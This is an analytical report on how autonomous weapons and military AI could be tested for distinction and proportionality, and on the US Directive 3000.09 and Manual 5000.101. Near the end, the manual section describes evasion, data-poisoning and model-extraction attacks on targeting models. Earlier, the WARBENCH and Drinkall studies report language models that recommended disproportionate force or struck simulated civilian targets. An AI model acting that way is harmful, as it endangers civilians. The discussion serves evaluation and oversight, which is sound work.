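To score a weapon on distinction, testers need to know the legal status of everyone and everything they put in front of it. This is easiest for objects such as tanks, which are recognizable by their appearance. A person's status can depend on what they are doing. Attackers may fire at a farmer while he carries ammunition to a mortar crew during a battle, but not once he has gone back to his field. They may not fire at a soldier who is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight. Testers would need actors or simulated people who change what they are doing, and a lawyer to label each person's status at each moment. Lawyers disagree about some cases, such as a civilian who drives an ammunition truck far behind the front.

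Testers also have to decide how much confidence to require before the weapon fires. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a fixed threshold, such as 95%, doesn't reflect how armed forces choose targets. If they are right, a weapon might need a higher threshold for a truck parked in a market than for one that is firing rockets, and testers would have to check whether the threshold changes with the situation.

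Some precautions are easy to score. Testers can have a school bus stop beside a target bridge after the weapon has begun its attack, and count how often the weapon breaks off. But the law requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on fuel, danger and the other weapons available. Having a drone circle a rocket launcher for ten minutes to get a better view is a precaution, but the launcher may fire on a town in the meantime. To score this, someone has to decide before the test how long the drone should wait.

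To test proportionality, testers need an estimate of the harm to civilians, an estimate of the military advantage, and a way to compare them. They can check the estimate of harm against a simulation of the blast, but people disagree about how to count harm. Provost and Wijenayake, in *Collateral kids*, argue that harm to a child must weigh more than harm to an adult, so testers who count every civilian equally are rejecting that view. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plans, which the weapon's sensors can't detect, and it can change quickly. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal on the day the enemy retreats across it and very little the day after.

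### How a 95% accurate weapon can be wrong half the time

Even the simplest measure of distinction can mislead. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians, and testers try it on 2,000 people, half of them fighters. It marks 950 of the fighters and, by mistake, 50 of the civilians, so 95% of those it marks are fighters. An army then uses it in a town where 1 person in 20 is a fighter:

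| Setting, with 2,000 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of those marked who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: half are fighters | 950 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Town: 1 in 20 is a fighter | 95 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 50% |
| Town: 1 in 100 is a fighter | 19 of 20 | 99 of 1,980 | 16% |

The classifier has not become worse. There are simply more civilians to make mistakes about. If f is the share of people who are fighters, the share of marked people who are fighters is:

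0.95f / (0.95f + 0.05(1 − f))

If an army required that at least 90% of the people the weapon marked be fighters, the weapon would pass in the trial and fail in both towns. It would meet the requirement only where at least 32% of the people were fighters. For 95% of the people marked in the first town to be fighters, while the weapon still found 95% of the fighters there, it could mislabel at most about 1 civilian in 380. The table also assumes that the error rates stay the same outside the trial, but the laboratory results on new surroundings give good reason to doubt that.

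Requiring the weapon to mark a person twice before attacking can help. If the two looks are independent, it would mark about 90 fighters and 5 civilians twice in the first town, which brings the share back to 95%. But a farmer whose shovel looks like a rifle in one video frame will probably look the same in the next. Looking again from another angle or at another time should help more, though testers would have to measure how much.

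Commanders should therefore combine the two error rates with an estimate of who is in the area. That estimate may be poor, and it can change within hours if the fighters leave. The law does not set a percentage at which the weapon is good enough. The same arithmetic applies to a soldier with the same error rates.

### When experts disagree about proportionality

*Unreliable protection*, by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, measured how far people agree about proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the team gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The experts did not agree, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the team had hoped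 experts would help find a number for converting military value into permitted casualties, "but they couldn't". A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

Disagreement among officers makes it hard to score a weapon by how often it agrees with them. Suppose 60% of officers would approve a strike and 40% would refuse. Two officers picked at random would agree with each other 52% of the time, while a weapon that always approved the strike would agree with 60% of them. The weapon would score higher than the officers, although it only follows the majority and nobody has shown that the majority is right.

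However, some cases are much clearer than others. Testers could ask officers and lawyers from several countries to judge a large set of cases and keep those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as bringing down an occupied apartment building to destroy one supply truck. They could require the weapon to get these right. By the zero-failure rule, 299 such cases without a mistake would support a failure rate below 1 in 100, but only for equally clear cases that resemble those in the test. For the disputed cases, testers could report what the weapon did without calling it right or wrong.

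Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, draws a different conclusion from the study. He would apply the principle by examining how the armed force reached its decision and how it investigated civilian harm afterwards. Testers could partly do this for a machine by checking whether it looked for civilians before firing and kept a record investigators could use. But a weapon could follow every step and still fire when far too many civilians were likely to die.

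### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed building legal rules into the weapon. In the late 2000s he and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is near a hospital", and compares them with a list of rules. The governor allows an attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule, drawn from the mission's orders, requires it.

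The governor then searches for the combination of weapon and release point that should stop the target with the least harm to civilians. A table sets how much collateral damage the governor permits, from none for a target with the lowest military importance to a high level for one with the highest.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

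These trials showed that the program applied its rules as designed. The team assumed accurate identification of targets, so the trials did not test whether a drone could recognise a funeral. The team also used made-up figures for weapons and acceptable damage. If another officer thought the convoy was not worth the lives in the taxi, no number of simulated runs would show who was right. A more recent proposal, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), likewise assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for proportionality and for protecting its own side. It is fairly easy to test programs that reason from such scores, but harder to produce the scores.

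### Doing at least as well as soldiers

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin proposes that an autonomous weapon should follow the law of war better than human soldiers do, though not necessarily perfectly, without doing its mission worse. He thinks this is achievable in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". A robot need not fire first to protect itself, and it doesn't get angry or seek revenge. It can also avoid the human tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with expectations, which Arkin says is believed to have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

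To apply this standard, testers need a measure of how soldiers behave. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin relies mainly on a US Army survey from the Iraq War, in which soldiers reported violations they had committed or seen. The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the law, but testers can't compare its results with a classifier's error rate. Violations such as beating a prisoner don't involve misidentifying anyone, and soldiers can't report mistakes they never noticed.

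Testers could instead put soldiers and the machine through the same simulated missions, but whichever did better might not do better in combat. The soldiers would not be exhausted or grieving for a friend, so they would probably behave better than they do in war, and the comparison would miss the main advantages that Arkin expects from machines. The missions would also be easier for the machine than war, because nobody would have spent months learning how to deceive it.

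### ASIMOV and readiness scores

DARPA has funded a more systematic attempt, the Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme, which develops benchmarks rather than weapons. "Military operational values" are the principles that guide military personnel, including adherence to the commander's intent. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the benchmarks should measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. As of late 2026, no official account of the programme's overall results or of a finished benchmark appears to be public.

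*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a DARPA-funded method that adopts ASIMOV's stated aim and reuses the convoy scenario. The method breaks the claim that a weapon acts ethically into smaller claims, as in an assurance case, until simulation evidence can support each one. The weapon then gets a score. For example, 0 means its proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum.

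Letters after the number can mark conduct that goes beyond what the law requires, such as accepting extra costs to reduce harm to civilians. In the paper's discussion of child soldiers, it may be legal to fire at a child who is openly attacking, but an ethical soldier would ask whether there is another way. The paper reports no test results, and the score depends heavily on the lawyer's judgement.

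*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) does report results. The paper never names ASIMOV, but it has DARPA funding and uses much of the same vocabulary, so it probably comes from the same effort. The researchers broke five Pentagon principles for AI, such as reliability and governability, into 135 things that a simulation can record, then tested a simulated drone that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups.

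The drone was good at classifying enemies and bystanders, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often broke the test's rule against marking targets near civilians, even in the easier set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. A test of recognition alone would have made the drone look ready. The rule also made the test easy to score, because it was stricter than the law, which sometimes permits attacks near civilians. Such strict rules avoid the disagreement over proportionality, but they make the weapon less useful, and an enemy could exploit them by parking radars beside apartment buildings.

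The final scores can be misleading. Each item in the test has a difficulty, and a drone's score for a group of items is the lowest difficulty among those it passed. The share of items it passed appears separately, as "confidence". In one example, a drone passes items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30 with 100% confidence. On its next run it fails only the easiest item, and its score rises to 50 with about 67% confidence. A buyer who looked only at the scores might choose the worse drone. Users can also adjust the tables that set the difficulties, so two organisations could give the same drone different scores.

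Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking principles down into measurements takes a lot of work by experts, and that a simulation can't measure some important things, such as whether a physical off switch works.

### Checklists and casualty counts

Researchers have also tested language models that recommend military actions, which raise the same legal questions although they are not weapons. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used them to judge the decisions by majority vote. The share of legally compliant decisions ranged from 31% for a small model to 92% for the best large one. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

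Checklists make scoring consistent, but the people who write them still disagree over proportionality. The three language models that judged the answers were also among the nine being tested, so they may have favoured answers like their own. A more robust finding is that compressing the weakest of the models small enough to run on a laptop, to save memory, cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. A developer who tests the full model but installs a compressed one in a drone would therefore not know how well the installed version complies.

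Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models and, without claiming to know the right answers, measured how often they chose civilian targets and how many simulated casualties they were willing to cause. One model averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and another 0.90. The casualty measure rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them, so a shorter test would have made the models look more restrained. A government can use such figures to choose between systems without agreeing on an exact limit, though it still has to decide whether even the most restrained one is acceptable.

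### In the Moment and agreement with people

DARPA (2022) launched another programme, In the Moment, for decisions that have no agreed right answer. It measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of people whom others trust. The researchers started with medical triage, which means choosing which casualties to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes their dataset, which labels each answer by the attitude it reflects, such as more or less aversion to risk. An AI passes by choosing the answer that fits the attitude it was set to match.

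In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether people trust an AI system more when it is matched to their own attitudes. They measured the attitudes of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, including how far each would put patients from their own unit first. The participants then saw decisions by several AI systems and rated their trust in each. Given a choice between a system set to match their attitudes and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time. But the correlation between matching and trust was only about 0.22, so matching explained around 5% of the variation in trust.

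According to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (January 2026), by the contractor Kitware, the programme has moved on to cybersecurity. DARPA aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate to the AI from 60% to 85%. The published results concern doctors and medics rather than decisions to attack.

This method can show whether an AI decides as a particular person would, but the person may be wrong. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an AI that perfectly matched a medic's preference for treating their own unit first could break the law. A weapon that matched a reckless commander's decisions would also get an excellent score. Greater delegation isn't always good either, as the Patriot crews in Iraq showed when they trusted their system too much.

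### Arguments about testing conduct

The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the campaign group Human Rights Watch doubt that machines can make these judgements in war, partly because lawful conduct depends on context and nobody can list every context in advance. A person running towards a soldier may be an attacker or a parent chasing a child. Testers can stage both cases, but not every variation of them.

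This alone doesn't rule out testing, since nobody lists every situation for soldiers either. Armies train them on a small number and expect them to apply what they have learned to others. But people have much more experience of how other people generalise than of how machine-learning software does. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, notes that the behaviour of such software can't be reliably predicted in conditions unlike those it was trained in. The objection is therefore strongest for a machine-learning system searching for fighters in a town, and much weaker for a weapon that encounters only a few kinds of object.

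Heather Roff and David Danks, two researchers who study trust in technology, distinguish reliability from a fuller kind of trust. A soldier trusts a comrade partly because she understands what he values, so she can predict what he will do in a situation neither has seen before. A good test record doesn't provide that understanding. This may not matter for a task that hardly varies, such as the one a navy gives Phalanx, but it matters more when a weapon will be used in situations its tests didn't cover. In the Moment measures whether people trust a system in something close to this fuller sense, but not whether that trust is justified.

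Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that no army tests an infantry recruit on 3,000 encounters with civilians before sending him to war. This is a fair objection to anyone who demands perfection from machines. Arkin also points out that Human Rights Watch called using precision-guided weapons in cities a moral imperative, and he thinks it contradictory to ban autonomous weapons before research has shown whether they would protect civilians better. But thousands of drones with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, while a soldier's mistakes are partly his own. Courts can also punish a soldier who breaks the law, but not a drone. These differences are reasons to ask for more evidence about the machine, even if its average error rate is the same as a soldier's.

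Another argument is that some uses, such as shooting down missiles, are narrow enough to test. This is convincing for a gun on a warship far from other traffic, because almost anything that flies straight at the ship at high speed is a missile. It is less convincing for the same task when the sky is crowded with aircraft that the weapon must not attack, as it was over Iraq, where Patriot shot down friendly aircraft.

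Defenders also say that the commander, not the weapon, makes the legal judgement. A commander can decide that an attack on a column of tanks in open farmland is proportionate, and then send a drone that only has to recognise tanks. This makes testing much easier, because testers can concentrate on the drone's errors while commanders are trained separately. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) reports that West Point cadets are trying software that gives an "ethical score" to their decisions about what to delegate to autonomous weapons. The score estimates how likely each decision is to comply with the law of armed conflict.

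The arrangement works only while the commander's judgement remains valid. Little will have changed if the drone attacks within a minute, but if it searches for hours, a column of refugees may enter the fields. Someone would then have to call the drone back, or the drone would have to recognise that the situation had changed, an ability that testers would also have to test. Commanders also need to know how the weapon performs in the kind of place where they plan to use it, and the base-rate example shows that they can't learn this from a single accuracy figure.

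The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Arkin supports a moratorium until autonomous weapons meet international standards, and says existing law already forbids their use until they can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality. States that must review the legality of new weapons also need some evidence of distinction and proportionality.

### If machine killing is wrong in itself

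Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is unethical, although the case for it is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He bases his argument on the reasons for the principle of distinction, which he thinks go beyond consequences. On this kind of view, attackers owe even an enemy soldier a form of respect, and they may fail to show it when a machine decides to kill him.

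The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman reject this kind of objection. Quoted in Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War*, they argue that consistent behaviour "to a specified level of performance" is what matters morally. Arkin goes further, arguing that there may be a moral duty to use robots if they would save civilian lives.

No trial can settle this disagreement, because it is about whether performance is all that matters. To work out which objection they hold, people can imagine an autonomous weapon that has fought for ten years without ever attacking a civilian or anyone who was surrendering. Better tests could in principle change the minds of those who would accept this weapon, because their concern was reliability. Anyone who would still reject it has a moral objection that test results cannot answer. Equally, convincing them that machine killing is permissible would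 not show that any particular weapon is safe to use.

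## What United States policy requires before fielding

The main United States rules for deciding whether to field autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which also defines these weapons. The directive requires tests that provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it doesn't say how often the weapon may fail. The decision therefore depends heavily on who judges the results, and in 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut about half its staff.

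### The two senior reviews

The Department of Defense directive requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Tests must also show that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. The weapon must be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do.

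The requirement about adversaries is the hardest to satisfy. For the tank-hunting drone, testers would have to predict how an enemy will respond to it, such as by hiding tanks under hay or making tractors look like tanks. They have to test only against "practicable" tricks, not every imaginable one, but they may not learn which tricks are practicable until the enemy has tried them.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which starts around the time engineers finish a preliminary design. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational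 use, so a military service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype.

| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real controls and training |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone will monitor for changes |
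| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials also verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The list for the second review, before fielding, omits this item, although relevant test results should be available by then. At that review, officials verify that the tests "assess" performance to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Thorough tests could meet this requirement even if they showed that the weapon was mediocre. The general policy of sufficient confidence still applies, but the checklist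 doesn't specify which results are good enough.

### Exemptions and waivers

The directive exempts many weapons from the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including drones that steer themselves into a target an operator has marked. So are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers. The remaining exemptions cover weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones and drone boats against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise these weapons, and their intended targets must be objects rather than people.

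Phalanx fits this description, and a Patriot battery guarding a base probably does too. Exempting such weapons is generally reasonable because their task is narrow and nobody has time to approve each shot. But the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 also thought they were defending themselves against a missile. An exemption based on a weapon's intended targets doesn't protect a crewed aircraft that the weapon misidentifies as one of them.

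Exempt weapons still have to be tested, but senior officials from outside the service don't have to review the results together. The directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the department buys it. It does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

A service in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its weapon as exempt. The department must document why it thinks an exemption applies. A working group can advise on doubtful cases, but only if the organisation developing the weapon asks. A fire-and-forget missile, for example, may count as semi-autonomous only because of the procedures its crew follows, and those can change in a war.

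Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The separate testing requirements still apply after a waiver, but without a review there might not be a senior official checking that the tests took place. Congress included a provision titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

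The public can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that, before the 2023 revision, no part of the department had triggered the full review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who confirmed this, still thought the policy had succeeded in committing the department to human judgement. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the services had kept their designs within the exemptions. After the revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of any particular weapon, so there is no public example of the evidence officials have accepted as sufficient.

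### Whether "sufficient" could be a number

The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains no figures. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because a jammer that selects the wrong radio does much less harm than a drone that selects the wrong vehicle. A failure rate per flight also can't be compared directly with a rate per hour.

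Officials could, however, set a figure for one weapon in one use. Suppose an army expects to launch 2,000 tank-hunting drones in a campaign, and each will pass about 20 civilian vehicles, for 40,000 encounters in all. If the government would accept an average of four attacks on civilian vehicles per campaign, the drone may attack at most 1 in 10,000 of those it passes. The zero-failure rule requires about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. With 20 tractors on the range, that is 1,500 flights. In practice it would take more, because the tractors on any one flight share the same light and weather. Testers would probably get most of the encounters from recorded images and use a smaller number of live flights to check that the images were realistic.

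Someone has to choose the number four in this example by weighing the lives at risk against what the drones are expected to achieve, because tests can't determine it. Governments may not want to admit that they have chosen such a number. They also have better reasons to object. Developers tend to concentrate on whatever is measured, and a failure rate from random trials is a poor guide to how the drones will perform against an enemy who looks for weaknesses. The army could address the second problem by also requiring, for example, that a skilled team with a captured drone fail to make it attack civilian vehicles in three months of trying.

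Even an imperfect number is useful if officials choose it before they see the results. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that whatever the weapon achieved was enough, and they have a strong reason to do so when a programme is late or expensive. The number could be kept secret and still serve this purpose, as long as the testers knew it.

### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, contains more detailed rules for weapons that use AI. It took effect in December 2024 and separates the data for an AI model into four sets. Developers use the training set to teach the model and the validation set, drawn from the same population, to check how well it is learning and adjust its settings. After training, developers and testers share a test set to measure what the model can do. Testers keep the fourth set,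 the independent test set, away from the developers.

The independent set must not share examples with the others, which prevents developers from tuning the model to the answers. Even a secret set would give a misleading score if its pictures were taken in the same July field as the training pictures, so the manual also requires the set to represent operations, mix familiar examples with unfamiliar ones, and allow for erroneous inputs.

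Testers are supposed to build the set around existing scenarios, such as the department's defence planning scenarios. This gives them a defensible starting point, but it ties the test to the wars planners expect. The standby procedure that contributed to Patriot's second friendly-fire loss would not have been in any such scenario, because commanders invented it during the war.

A withheld set also becomes less useful each time testers use it. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a model, each of which would recognise 90% of vehicles in the long run, and testers score all of them on the same 1,000 pictures. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best would typically score about 92% by luck alone. The army would overstate the model's ability if it fielded that version and quoted its score, even though no developer had seen the pictures. The manual describes a set that testers will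 enlarge over time, and they could avoid this problem by scoring the chosen version again on new pictures.

Test organisations also have to define what counts as an adequate test. The manual gives two examples of measures they could use:

- How much the test data differ from the training data. This would have exposed the weakness of the standard MSTAR radar test, in which the viewing angles differ by only two degrees.
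- Whether the test data include the combinations of features found in the real operating environment. If farmers near the front drive caged tractors in snow, for example, the test data should include caged tractors in snow.

Both measures are useful, but the manual does not specify how close a match must be. The second also requires a good description of the battlefield, which testers may lack. If nobody has heard about the cages, for example, the data can appear complete without them.

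The manual requires testing the system against attacks on the AI itself. In an evasion attack, the enemy causes a finished model to make a mistake, perhaps by covering a tank with patterned netting so that the model classifies it as a truck. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the data that developers or testers use. An enemy who gained access to the training pictures could change the label to "truck" on every tank that has a white stripe, and later paint white stripes on its own tanks. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this, because the model would still recognise tanks without stripes. Testers must also consider whether an enemy could learn about the model by sending it queries or extracting information from it.

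Another useful rule requires testers to test the model as part of the whole weapon and consider what happens when developers compress it to fit the weapon's computer. In the WARBENCH study, one language model complied with the law far less often after compression.

The manual's biggest gap is its stated exclusion of generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. An update is planned when test methods for the excluded types mature. At least one finalist in DARPA's simulated dogfights used reinforcement learning. A weapon trained with reinforcement learning still has to pass operational tests under the directive, but the manual has no test procedures suited to the way it learned.

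It is reasonable not to prescribe methods that nobody trusts yet, but the missing procedures seem a poor reason to test less, because the difficulty of testing these systems is a reason for caution. According to LawAI, a research organisation, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to develop a more general tool, a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

### Approving one task at a time

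The Pentagon's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems gives non-binding advice. It recommends assurance cases, which set out the argument connecting the evidence to each claim. It also recommends task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks in particular conditions and add more as evidence accumulates. Air forces similarly qualify pilots for daytime flying before night flying.

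An army could first approve the tank-hunting drone to fly a route and return, then to find and report vehicles, and only then to attack tanks on open farmland in daylight. During the second stage, the drone could record what it would have attacked. This would give the army evidence from a real battlefield for the third stage's assurance case, without letting a machine choose whom to kill.

The comparison with pilots has limits. An instructor can assume that a pilost who lands well by day has learned something about landing in general, but a recognition model may have learned little that carries over to the next task. Certifying each task separately also doesn't certify the whole mission. Suppose a mission has five tasks, and testers run 299 trials of each without a failure. They can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate for any one task is below 1%. For the whole mission, they can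 claim only a rate below about 5%, and their confidence that all five claims are true together may be as low as 75%. Raising that to 95% would take 459 failure-free trials of each task. They would also have to test the transitions between tasks, such as whether the drone still recognises a tank after it has started to dive.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. Officials may have finished a new version without releasing it, or they may be late.

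The memorandum also requires annual reviews. CSIS points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Revisions would come much faster than before. Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, described the 2023 version as its first major update (*NOTEWORTHY*, 2023). Annual reviews would make it easier to add lessons from recent wars. But they could also leave developers unsure which standard a weapon will have to meet, because many weapons take longer than a year to build.

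*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. Senator Gallego is more worried about the safeguards. In DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warns that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also thinks adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents so that allies stop letting American forces use their bases. If so, a rare failure could be more dangerous than its average frequency suggests, because an enemy could choose when and where it happened.

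The White House memorandum still calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October. It also proposes a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress funds it. But it tells agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available "without delay". Many of these models are generative AI, which Manual 5000.101 does not cover, so the new methods will have to cover it soon if testing is to keep up with the models' release to agencies.

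### Who judges the evidence

None of the three officials who approve fielding runs a test organisation. The under secretary who oversees developmental testing takes part in the first review, which comes before most of the tests, but not in the second. DOT&E, the independent test office, has a representative on the working group that supports the reviews but no vote on the decision. The officials therefore depend on advisers to assess the evidence, and of these DOT&E has the least interest in a favourable assessment.

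In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to about 45. His memorandum said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The order reduced the number of people who can notice that a test was too easy, but it did not by itself cancel any tests, because the armed services conduct them. The office sets standards, approves test plans, and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. Because the office also issued Manual 5000.101, its smaller staff would have to write the procedures it lacks for reinforcement learning and generative AI.

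DOT&E may shrink further. The latest Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would give the office more to do. The act would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing, and would require DOT&E to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

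In August 2026, the Pentagon also removed the office's public reports. Outsiders had used them to learn, for example, how Patriot did in its flight tests. A report that lists a weapon's weaknesses is useful to an enemy, but publishing the reports also made it harder for officials to ignore bad results, as they had with Patriot before 2003.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon argues that slow approval also leads to deaths. If soldiers have no defence against enemy drones, some of them will die during an extra year of testing. A long test can also measure performance against outdated threats, because opponents in Ukraine change their drones and jammers within months. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says that rivals are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

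Hegseth has applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson said the responsible task force would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves quickly. A corrected version of the order, issued in November, aims to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

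His AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 goes further. According to the Arms Control Association, it requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of suppliers' AI models and implies that the department will reconsider earlier restraints. The strategy also treats testing and certification as possible obstacles to fast fielding, and lets officials waive requirements that the law does not impose. Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are department policy, so officials can waive them more easily than a statute, which is the main practical reason for the Senate committee's proposal to put the review process into law.

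Critics such as former DOT&E directors Schmidt and Guertin reply that faults missed in testing may appear in combat. In his letter, Gallego asked how the department is balancing rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm during development and testing.

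The argument for fielding weapons quickly is strongest for those that shoot down drones over a base, because the threat is immediate and few civilians are likely to be in the way. The directive already exempts many of these weapons from senior review and allows waivers for other urgent cases, so it is less clear why the rules for the remaining weapons need to be looser. The remaining weapons include drones that search for people or vehicles where civilians live, and an early mistake with one of these drones is likely to kill someone who had no part in the decision to accept the risk.

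A new command could change who arranges the tests. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial capability by October 2027 and that officials want Congress to let it buy its own equipment. The memo sets no test requirements, but Directive 3000.09 would still apply because it covers every organisation in the department. The directive makes each organisation responsible for testing the weapons it develops, so a command created to field drones quickly would also be in charge of the tests that could delay them.

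The Senate committee's draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If operators reported honestly, reviewers could compare a weapon's test results with what happened after they approved it, and learn whether their confidence in it was justified.

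## Legal reviews and international proposals

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense. The closest thing to an international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether they could use a new weapon lawfully. The article doesn't mention tests or set a standard of evidence. That omission matters little for a rifle, because a soldier decides whom to shoot, but someone reviewing an autonomous weapon has to judge how the weapon itself will select targets, and can hardly do so without test results. States have discussed adding international rules on testing and predictability, but in November 2026 they agreed only to continue talking.

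### What Article 36 requires

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, as Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* explains. The prohibition may apply in all circumstances, as with poison gas, or only in some. An army that imports a drone has the same duty as one that builds its own. Reviewers consider the weapon's expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

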